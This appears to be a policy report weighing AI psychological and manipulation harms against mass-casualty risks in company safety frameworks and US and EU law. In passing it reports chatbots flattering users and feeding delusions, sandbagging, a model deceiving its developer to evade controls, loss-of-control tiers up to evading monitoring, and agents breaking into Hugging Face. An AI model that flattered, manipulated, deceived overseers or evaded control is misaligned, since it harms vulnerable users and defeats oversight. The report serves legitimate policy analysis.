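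In English law, a negligence claim for psychiatric harm requires a recognised psychiatric illness, so ordinary grief or fear isn't enough. After the 1989 crush at Hillsborough stadium, which killed 97 football supporters, relatives who had seen or heard of the disaster sued over their own psychiatric injuries. The House of Lords rejected their claims in *Alcock* (1991). It held that people who hadn't been in danger themselves must have had a close tie of love and affection with a victim and been near the event or its immediate aftermath.

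Judges have given practical reasons for these limits. Distress is easier to fake than a broken leg, one careless act can upset thousands of people, and damages could grow far out of proportion to the fault. These are defensible reasons for caution in court, but they don't show that the suffering matters less, so an AI company would be wrong to measure harm by its legal exposure.

The reasons for limiting emotional distress claims also apply unevenly to chatbots. A complete chat log is better evidence than most people claiming emotional distress have, though it can't prove that the chatbot caused the illness. The limits matter most for survivors, because someone who came through a delusion without physical injury may find it harder to fit a claim into the existing legal categories than a family suing over a death by suicide.

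### Holding users responsible

People don't choose to catch a virus from a stranger, but believing a chatbot can look like a choice. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the risks people accept from voluntary activities, such as skiing, are about a thousand times as great as the involuntary risks they accept for similar benefits. Chatbot use is voluntary, and OpenAI made a similar argument when it blamed Raine's misuse of ChatGPT.

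The experts in the Delphi study held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks. They rated AI users, and members of the public affected by AI, as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks but at most moderately responsible for dealing with them. One expert compared the situation with social media, where individuals share false claims but platforms are in a much better position to stop them.

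Holding users responsible is reasonable up to a point. Adults are entitled to odd beliefs and bad decisions, and few people would want a company to correct their religion. If a chatbot gives someone honest reasons and he makes a foolish choice, he is mostly responsible. The argument is much weaker when the chatbot has flattered him into the choice, and it hardly works for a child. People who make it also tend to assume that only gullible people fall for flattery, which the work of Cheng's and Chandra's teams contradicts.

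### A field that began with extinction

The causes so far apply to nearly everyone, but safety teams also differ from the public because of where their field came from. One of its early centres was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where philosophers studied threats to humanity's survival. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts about machines as capable as humans and the superintelligence that might follow. The experts put the chance that this development would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Researchers whose field began with threats to human survival will naturally compare every other harm with extinction.

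In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Researchers in the field also considered AI's influence on people, but often as a means to something worse. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, recently listed ways AI could kill everyone, he began with "complete chaos just by talking to people" and then moved on to viruses, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

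This history explains the field's priorities but doesn't show whether they are right. The founders may have focused on extinction because it is the most important risk. But that focus can persist even after the reasons for it no longer hold, because a field that hires biologists and security specialists will keep working on problems that suit their skills.

#### Links to national security

Governments have strengthened this tendency. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its US counterpart dropped "safety" from its name a few months later and took on a similar focus.

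A security agency's choice of experts can affect which risks seem serious, since a panel of child psychiatrists would probably bring up different risks than a panel of security professionals. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 professionals with experience in areas such as CBRN, cybersecurity, intelligence and military planning. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

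Security agencies have good reason to work on weapons, because they hold classified information that nobody else can use. Treating their list of risks as a ranking of everything that matters would be a bias. They don't ignore influence entirely, since the UK institute's Challenge Fund paid for Full Fact's study of AI fakes.

#### What people can agree on and test

Hardly anyone defends bioweapons, so a company can refuse to help make them without taking a political side. Rules against manipulation are much more contentious, because someone has to decide which changes of belief count as harmful. Even people who agree on the danger disagree about how to address it. Loth and Pahl surveyed disinformation experts, and 30% chose government regulation as the most effective measure, more than chose any other, but 15% rated it the least effective.

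Broad political agreement is a defensible reason to start with bioweapons, because a safeguard that everyone supports is more likely to survive, but it has nothing to do with how severe the harm is. The difference in agreement between physical and psychological harms is also smaller than it looks. Scientists disagree strongly about how much ordinary virology a chatbot should refuse, while nobody disputes that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a teenager's suicide. Safeguards are politically difficult when they concern opinions about immigration, but not for most of the cases that have reached court.

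Weapons risks also suit the tests that companies already run. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from evaluations of what models can do and from expert assessments. A company can give a model a virology exam before release, but it can't so easily find out whether a lonely user will be dependent on the model after six months. Forecasters face a similar constraint. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes asking a panel about deaths that AI directly causes, losses from cybercrime and major economies backsliding into authoritarianism. These are much easier to count or date than a loss of independent judgement. It is sensible to test for the harms that can be tested, but it is a bias to assume that a harm must be small because there is no test for it.

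### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics have long suspected that companies like talking about extinction because it demands little of them. An opinion piece in The Wire Science argues that warning about a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice than addressing the harms AI already causes. If attention is limited, coverage of killer machines could leave less of it for biased software, false information or lost jobs.

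*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

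This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum post about the study, argues that different worries about AI generally go together. But even if people can easily worry about two risks at once, a safety team can't spend the same salary on both. The experiments measured how readers felt after seeing headlines. They didn't measure how companies assign their engineers or how many hours parliaments spend on each subject, which is often what critics of the field are complaining about.

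The threat of extinction may not even hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the threat with their own lives. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work, but their conclusion fits the surveys.

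### What named victims have changed

People respond strongly to a victim with a name and a face. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, participants gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. In AI, this effect draws attention to psychological harm, because chatbot cases have named victims while AI-assisted pandemics have none.

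The reaction to Adam Raine's death was quick. His parents sued in August 2025. The next month, his father testified before a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. Other families' lawsuits and earlier reporting also contributed to this response, but years of research on sycophancy had not produced a comparable one.

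Warnings of extinction regained attention in the summer of 2026. For most of the previous two years, the people making them had seemed to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. In Prospect's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, a columnist asked readers to pay some attention to a less dramatic finding, that chatbots from several countries repeat Chinese state propaganda because so much of it is in their training data.

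Named victims have made suicides and delusions much harder for companies to ignore. Influence that changes millions of people slightly remains easy to ignore, because no one can point to a person whose life it ruined and no parent will testify about it. A team that let lawsuits set its agenda would replace one bias with another, toward harms that have identifiable victims.

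## How safety frameworks and laws rank these harms

OpenAI added parental controls within weeks of the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, but it didn't respond by changing its safety framework, which can delay a release. It had dropped the framework's thresholds for persuasion in April 2025, four months before the lawsuit.

### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI meant these to be the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. The framework rated persuasion by the quality of human persuasion a model could supply at almost no cost (OpenAI, 2023).

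| Level | What the model can match | What OpenAI feared |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are everywhere |
| **Medium** | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Cheap labour for biased journalism, campaigns and scams |
| **High** | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| **Critical** | Nobody, because it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy |

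Under these rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could keep developing one only if it scored high or lower.

The scale measured how well a model could persuade people. It didn't measure emotional dependence or how readily a model went along with a user's false beliefs, so a chatbot that was unpersuasive but confirmed users' delusions would have scored low.

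OpenAI published risk ratings with its major releases. In August 2024, GPT-4o only just reached medium for persuasion. Its articles on political topics were no more persuasive overall than those of professional writers, but they were more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI tested o1, released later that year, using a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Raters found o1's replies more persuasive than a random human reply roughly 80% to 90% of the time, and OpenAI again rated the risk medium. It gave o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 the same rating in early 2025. Persuasion was the only category in which all of these models reached medium, the highest rating OpenAI's rules allowed for a release.

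OpenAI would probably have found newer models hard to rate. In the contest that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran, AI beat ordinary survey workers, who are close to the "randomly chosen person" of the medium level, by 8.2 points. It also beat elite debaters. But a debater who does well in a typed conversation isn't a country-wide change agent, and OpenAI had no level in between. OpenAI also didn't explain how to test a model against a country-wide change agent.

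### Testing persuasion against the five criteria

The second version of the framework, which OpenAI published on 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI limited it to risks of *severe harm*, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

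The higher threshold can't fully explain why OpenAI removed persuasion. The 2023 framework already defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI later made the number of victims more precise, but 16 months earlier it had thought persuasion could cause harm on a similar scale.

The new version also introduced five criteria for tracking a risk, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't say which criterion they failed. The table below is one attempt to identify it.

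| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Persuasion | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Passes, by a long path | Passes, by a short path |
| **Measurable** | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful | Passes, with gaps |
| **Severe** | A plausible scenario that reaches the severe-harm bar | Doubtful | Passes clearly |
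| **Net new** | An outcome out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost or for that actor | Probably passes | Passes for novices |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable** | Harm that people feel at once or can't remedy | Mostly fails | Passes clearly |

A harm is plausible if there is an identifiable path to it, which is a low bar. For example, AI-written rumours could lead enough infected people to ignore isolation rules that an epidemic grows instead of shrinking. That path has more steps than the path from a working pathogen to an outbreak, and each extra step gives someone a chance to intervene.

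Biological risk is easier to measure realistically than persuasion, but not by as much as OpenAI's decision suggests. Persuasion experiments have involved tens of thousands of people, far more than have ever taken part in a biological uplift trial. But researchers pay the participants to listen, so the results don't closely match what would happen in an election. OpenAI's biological tests follow an attack more closely, through five stages it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Even so, models' good scores on biology questions didn't translate into clear success for novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

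Whether persuasion is severe enough to meet OpenAI's definition depends on whether deaths spread over time count, and the definition doesn't require them to happen in one event. The earlier illustration assumed that 1% of suicides among ChatGPT's users were attributable to it. At that rate, the attributable deaths would pass 2,000 within two years. But they would come mostly from sycophancy or missed warning signs, not from the persuasive skill that OpenAI used to test. The definition also counts only casualties and economic damage, so a rigged election or a population that had stopped thinking for itself wouldn't qualify, however serious people thought it was.

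Persuasion meets the "net new" criterion even though propaganda is much older than AI, because the criterion also covers scale and cost. In 2021 nobody could hold a million individual political conversations for about five cents each. Biological weapons meet it in a similar way. Governments made them long before 2021, so the new element at OpenAI's lower threshold is that a novice might be able to make them.

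Persuasion most clearly fails the last criterion. Most of the effect of a political conversation fades within weeks, rivals can answer back, and a company can withdraw a bad update, whereas a contagious virus is hard to contain even when everybody knows about it. Exceptions include suicides, an election won by a few thousand votes, and a regime that uses AI to make itself permanent. But suicides are mostly a different problem from persuasion, and the permanent regime is speculative.

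Putting biology ahead of persuasion was defensible, but OpenAI didn't apply the criteria equally strictly to every risk. AI self-improvement doesn't injure anyone directly either, but OpenAI tracks it because faster AI research could create new dangers before people can manage them. The same reasoning could apply to persuasion, which may cause harm indirectly by weakening a society's response to disasters.

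OpenAI's decision not to make persuasion a *Research Category* is harder to understand. OpenAI created this second list for capabilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The list includes nuclear and radiological risks, as well as *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better measurements for these capabilities, and persuasion seems to need the same work.

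In 2023 OpenAI had grouped tests of deception and social engineering with persuasion. In 2025 it kept both but moved deception to "Undermining Safeguards" and social engineering to "Long-range Autonomy", where a model might have to trick someone to complete a cyberattack. OpenAI therefore kept studying how a model might fool people who stand in its way or supervise it, but the framework no longer covered fooling the user.

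### How people reacted to the removal

Critics told Fortune in April 2025 that the change was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had founded an organisation that detects political deepfakes, said models were becoming more persuasive and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and democracy, argued that the danger depends on the audience, and that persuasion could be an existential threat to a child or to people living under an authoritarian government.

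An AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously thought the change was reasonable, saying that terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion, that the risk was hard to evaluate before release, and that it was unclear which chatbot statements would be plainly unacceptable. This argument is good for political opinions but poor for encouraging suicide, which nearly everyone finds unacceptable. However, OpenAI had never included encouraging suicide in the category.

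Some people worried about parts of the new framework unrelated to persuasion. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity, and noted that OpenAI hadn't yet decided how to respond to models at the Critical level. The removal of the persuasion category was probably a side issue for people who mainly fear an AI system escaping human control.

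Etzioni's suspicion about revenue is hard to test because there is no public evidence about what OpenAI's leaders were thinking. Dropping the category removed a rule that might have delayed profitable models, but OpenAI also restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, which presumably loses it some customers.

Ten days after the new framework came out, OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The old persuasion category probably couldn't have stopped the update, because nobody had designed its tests to detect flattery. The episode is therefore a better reason to add a new category than to restore the old one.

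### What OpenAI does instead

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. It also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and gave as examples its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from, and its support for state bills on labelling AI content. Those measures can expose a fake photograph but won't help much with a persuasive chatbot, since people seem to be about as easy to persuade even when they know they are talking to AI.

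The Model Spec covers more of what can go wrong in a conversation. It prohibits political manipulation and, since February 2025, has also instructed models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI organised the October 2026 revision around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The last two are the most relevant to the harms that worry psychiatrists.

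OpenAI has also set "red lines", including a promise not to let anyone use its models for manipulation at scale or to undermine human autonomy. According to thezvi, the October revision left the red lines unchanged. On paper, manipulation therefore ranks high in the Model Spec.

But the Model Spec describes how a model should behave and sets no test score at which OpenAI must stop a release. CNA reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised version. The rule against sycophancy was two months old when OpenAI released the update that broke it. A capability threshold wouldn't guarantee better behaviour either, but it would require OpenAI to run a test, publish the result and explain its decision.

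OpenAI has taken some steps towards such checks outside the Preparedness Framework. After the GPT-4o episode, it said it would formally treat behaviour problems, such as deception or personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The company's safety work therefore extends beyond the framework, but mental health doesn't have the public thresholds or the formal chain of decisions that biology has.

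#### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

Constantin names two causes, both involving hacking, for the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026: the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also announced new monitoring software that samples every piece of text a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The software adds about 20% to the computing power needed, and OpenAI requires it for training its most capable models.

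That is a large expense, and it indicates the company's priorities better than a list of categories does. According to Steven Adler, OpenAI's existing software for detecting over-validation led to no action in the Brooks case.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) added to the confusion about what OpenAI tracks by listing "harmful persuasion" among the framework's high-risk areas, 16 months after OpenAI had removed it. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Yet when it announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, it still linked to the April 2025 version. No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by the end of October 2026. Since hacking prompted the rewrite, there is little reason to expect persuasion to return with it.

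### Manipulation returns as a legal duty

"Harmful manipulation" returned as a risk category in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document announced in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The framework also covers cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to show how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

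OpenAI sets out tiers of capability for three of the four risks. For CBRN, a Tier 1 model gives little more help than a search engine does, a Tier 2 model helps novices create known threats, and a Tier 3 model helps experts develop new ones or does the whole job without people. The tiers for cyber offence are similar. For loss of control, they range from a model that deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests to one that evades human control in ways no monitoring can reliably detect.

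The same chapter has a heading for manipulation but no tiers under it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area". This description is odd because OpenAI defined four levels of persuasion in 2023 and rated models against them for months. The old top levels were nearly untestable, which is a fair reason not to reuse them unchanged. But OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of those exploratory too.

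The company believes that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing before it. This is sensible for influence operations, because a single request for a post about immigration looks innocent until an investigator finds two hundred accounts making the same request. Test scores are also a poor guide to how many people an operator can reach.

Monitoring has a serious limit, though, because developers can't monitor models that people download and run privately. OpenAI itself has released models that anyone can download, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have already made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

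OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The definition isn't strictly limited to those examples, but OpenAI clearly didn't write it with users' mental health in mind. A chatbot that feeds a lonely man's delusion, for instance, isn't carrying out a strategy or a coordinated campaign.

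### The European code

OpenAI's wording closely follows the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused.

The Code lists the same four risks, and signatories must assess all of them for their most capable models. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Long conversations, personalised targeting and influence that people can't reasonably detect all increase the risk. Including decision-makers matters because an AI system that manipulated one finance minister could do great damage without reaching a mass audience.

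The Code ranks manipulation alongside weapons more firmly than any company does voluntarily. For each of the four listed risks, it appears to require measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It seems to allow other ways of deciding whether a risk is acceptable only for risks outside the list. If so, OpenAI's empty heading doesn't meet the Code's requirements, and regulators could ask the company to fill it.

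The Code also covers harm to individuals, but mainly after it has happened. Signatories must report serious incidents, which include the death of one person and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. A company could therefore have to report a user's psychosis without ever having had to test for the risk. Article 5 of the AI Act also covers harm to individual users, but only from the techniques it prohibits.

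### Google and Anthropic

Of the three leading companies, only Google has a formal threshold for manipulation. Google introduced it in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*) and kept it in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

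The procedure is the same as for biology. Google runs early warning tests and sets an alert level slightly below the threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, staff must write a *safety case*, an argument, which other people can check, that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google won't release the model publicly until its internal reviewers accept that argument. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are part of the research behind these tests. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model hadn't reached the manipulation threshold.

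Google still treats manipulation as less urgent in some respects. It labels its manipulation threshold exploratory. It also argues against very costly security for models that cross it, because harm from manipulation has a "lower velocity" and society can defend itself, but for biological threats it stresses how hard defences are to build. The practical difference is small for now, since Google recommends the same protection against theft for models that cross its CBRN, cyber or manipulation threshold.

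A larger difference appeared in April 2026, when Google added *Tracked Capability Levels* for harm that would be significant but not severe. It created one for CBRN and one for misalignment. A model that could help with a small chemical attack now triggers a review, but no equivalent level covers a model that could defraud a few thousand pensioners. Google says it may add levels for other risks as its understanding develops. Manipulation would be an obvious candidate, because most of its documented harm is significant but not severe.

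Google classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors". Its manipulation threshold therefore does not cover users who become dependent on Gemini without anyone intending it, and other parts of Google have to deal with that problem.

Anthropic has never had a threshold for persuasion. In its 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it didn't understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds it applied to its models in 2026 cover chemical and biological weapons, and there is no equivalent for manipulation. In December 2025, when Anthropic described its plan for complying with SB 53, it named the risks of cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

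Like OpenAI, Anthropic deals with manipulation mainly through rules for the model's behaviour. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model never to manipulate people and treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. But manipulating a user isn't on Anthropic's short list of absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, which does include helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

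This is a ranking, though a fairly reasonable one. An absolute rule works best when cases are clear, and a request for a nerve agent is much easier to recognise than the point where encouragement becomes manipulation. That ambiguity is a good reason to let the model use judgement, but not a reason for Anthropic to avoid measuring how often that judgement fails. The study by Sharma and colleagues shows that the company can measure this.

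### How a single-incident rule excludes scattered harm

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's summary in its Frontier Governance Framework mentions fatalities but not serious injuries.

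Under the law, whether an event is a catastrophe depends on the number of victims in a single incident. An attacker who used a model to make a poison and killed 51 people in a railway station would have caused a catastrophe. A chatbot that contributed to 1,060 suicides in a year would not, even though about twenty times as many people had died, because each suicide is a separate incident and deaths from separate incidents are not added together.

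A family's lawyer might reply that the incident was the release of a faulty update, which reached hundreds of millions of people on one day. A court might even accept this. The claim would still fail, because the model must also have done one of the things on a short list:

- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, in either case without meaningful human oversight
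- evaded the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover ordinary manipulation, whether of one user or of a whole electorate. It does include theft by false pretences, so an AI system that ran a billion-dollar fraud on its own could meet the definition if the losses formed a single incident. SB 53 also requires companies to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but that requirement doesn't cover deceiving users.

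The single-incident rule lets a legislature require advance planning for disasters without covering every defective product, and one large event is easy to recognize. Courts can also compensate the victims of smaller harms one at a time, whereas no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. But that argument depends on courts compensating those victims, and tort law is at its weakest on psychological injury. The rule also gives companies no reason to add up scattered harms, and adding them up is the only way to find out how large they are.

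In the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, a *critical harm* meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. It did not have to come from a single incident.

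In theory, that definition could have covered scattered suicides. New York treats intentionally helping someone die by suicide as manslaughter, so a chatbot that did this in 100 cases might have met the definition, although it would have been extremely hard to prove that the chatbot had the required state of mind. Later amendments, agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, brought the law much closer to California's. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

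The EU's definition is almost the opposite. Under the AI Act, a *systemic risk* comes from a model's reach or from its foreseeable effects on things like public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. Harm scattered across many people fits this definition well. The experts who wrote the Code could have listed damage to users' mental health as a fifth risk under this definition, but they chose not to, which leaves companies to decide whether it is systemic.

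### Separate laws for companion chatbots

American states have dealt with users' mental health in separate laws that don't mention catastrophe. These are some of the main ones in force.

| Law | In force since | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York's law on AI companions** | November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
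| **California's SB 243** | January 2026 | Have a protocol against content that encourages suicide; tell users it is AI if they might think otherwise; give known minors a break reminder every three hours and keep sexual material from them | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| **Illinois's law on AI therapy** | August 2025 | Don't offer therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use AI only in supporting roles | The state's professional regulator, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation |

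These laws reverse the order of SB 53. They don't require proof that 50 people were hurt, and in California one injured user is enough. They apply to products already on the market, whether or not the model is at the frontier. A cheap companion app built on an old model is subject to the same duties as one built on a new model, which is appropriate because emotional dependence doesn't require a very capable one.

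They require much less preparation, however. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish their methods. SB 243 requires operators to publish their suicide protocols and, from July 2027, report each year on how often they referred users to crisis services. SB 243 doesn't require a trial of whether the product makes people worse. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a total ban on minors using such tools.

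Lawmakers understandably concentrated on suicide and children. These cases have the worst outcomes and the least disagreement, and they were in the news. SB 243, for example, protects users very much like Adam Raine.

It is less certain which products the laws cover. New York's law applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a general assistant built for office work. California's definition includes systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, which seems to fit ChatGPT much better, though it exempts customer service bots and some others. Many of the best-known cases involve general assistants, so whether the laws cover such cases depends on how courts read these definitions.

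Even where they apply, the duties don't fit delusions very well. Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, so a reminder every three hours would have given him roughly 100 notices that he was talking to a machine. He already knew that, and wanted to know whether his mathematics was real. A suicide protocol wouldn't have helped either, since by his account the suicidal thoughts came after the delusion broke.

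The woman with epilepsy would have been just as hard to protect. She was an adult who wanted to feel better and had no wish to die, so her conversations might not have triggered a crisis referral. The risk she faced was too small in scale for a safety framework to cover, and it was not the kind that companion chatbot laws address.

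## Whether safety work should give these harms higher priority

Priority depends on where an AI company's next safety researcher or a funder's next million dollars would do the most good. A gap in the rules isn't by itself a reason to move staff to work on it. Even when a harm is enormous, working on it can be a poor use of the next researcher's time, because nobody knows how to reduce it or because plenty of capable people are already trying.

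### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often divide this question into three factors. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, Holden Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013 for the organisation that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014.

*Importance* is the good that solving the whole problem would do. *Tractability* is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is how big a percentage increase one more person or dollar represents, so it is highest where few people work. If $I$ is the importance, $T$ the tractability and $R$ the number of people already at work, the value of one more person is roughly

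$$\frac{I \times T}{R}$$

Suppose one problem kills 1,000 people a year, 500 people work on it, and $T$ is 0.05. One more worker would save about 0.1 lives a year. Another problem kills 100 people a year, but 20 people work on it and $T$ is 0.1, so one more worker would save 0.5. The next hire should go to the smaller problem. If $T$ stays the same, that advantage disappears once 100 people work on it. The smaller problem can therefore merit the next 80 hires even if its team should remain much smaller than the other one.

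Estimates of tractability are usually crude. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, asks how much of a problem we would solve by doubling the resources spent on it, and suggests 10% to 100% for easy problems and perhaps 1% for hard ones. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the charity gives neglectedness too much weight. This criticism has some merit for research on chatbots, which may have few researchers because the companies hold the data. In that case, hiring more researchers won't help much until they get access.

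### The two arguments

Both arguments take it as given that the harms are large. The argument for higher priority is:

1. Psychological and influence-based harms from AI are large.
2. Developers can prevent a good part of them with methods that exist or are within reach.
3. Developers won't do enough of this unless safety researchers and funders put more work into it.
4. The measures would cost users less than they save.
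5. So more of the next effort should go to these harms.

The argument against is:

1. Mass-casualty risks are also large, and people can't correct a catastrophe afterwards.
2. Lawsuits, regulators, doctors and bad publicity already push developers to reduce psychological harm.
3. Measures that go beyond this pressure either don't work or restrict what adults can hear and say.
4. Effort spent on these harms comes out of the effort spent on mass-casualty risks.
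5. So the next effort should stay where it is.

### Training models to flatter less

Training can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reports that after it added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for such guidance. The model also improved in other areas. Anthropic was evaluating its own model, but the result is plausible because training seems to have caused much of the problem.

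*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one method. The researchers take an exam question and add a statement that the user likes a wrong answer. They then train the model to answer this version the same way it answers the original. They also measure its accuracy on ordinary questions to check for side effects.

That check can't detect one important side effect, that a model may become less likely to correct itself when given good evidence, because the user in these questions never offers any. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user merely objected and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given good evidence, using four small models that anyone can download.

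Training a model to resist pressure often made it resist evidence as well. In the worst case, one of Meta's Llama models gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking test, but also accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. A chatbot like that might have resisted pressure from Allan Brooks, but it might also have rejected a mathematician's explanation of its mistake.

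Training on both goals together worked better. On questions about obscure people and works, the same Llama model gave in 46.9 points less often and accepted evidence 13.5 points more often. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and test, the two behaviours didn't improve together. Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same internal components, which would explain why changing only one is hard. Larger models may be easier to train selectively, though nobody has shown this with the same tests.

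### OpenAI's October 2025 changes

The best-documented attempt to reduce psychological harm came in October 2025, when OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance. OpenAI also began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimated that replies falling short of its own rules dropped by 65% to 80%.

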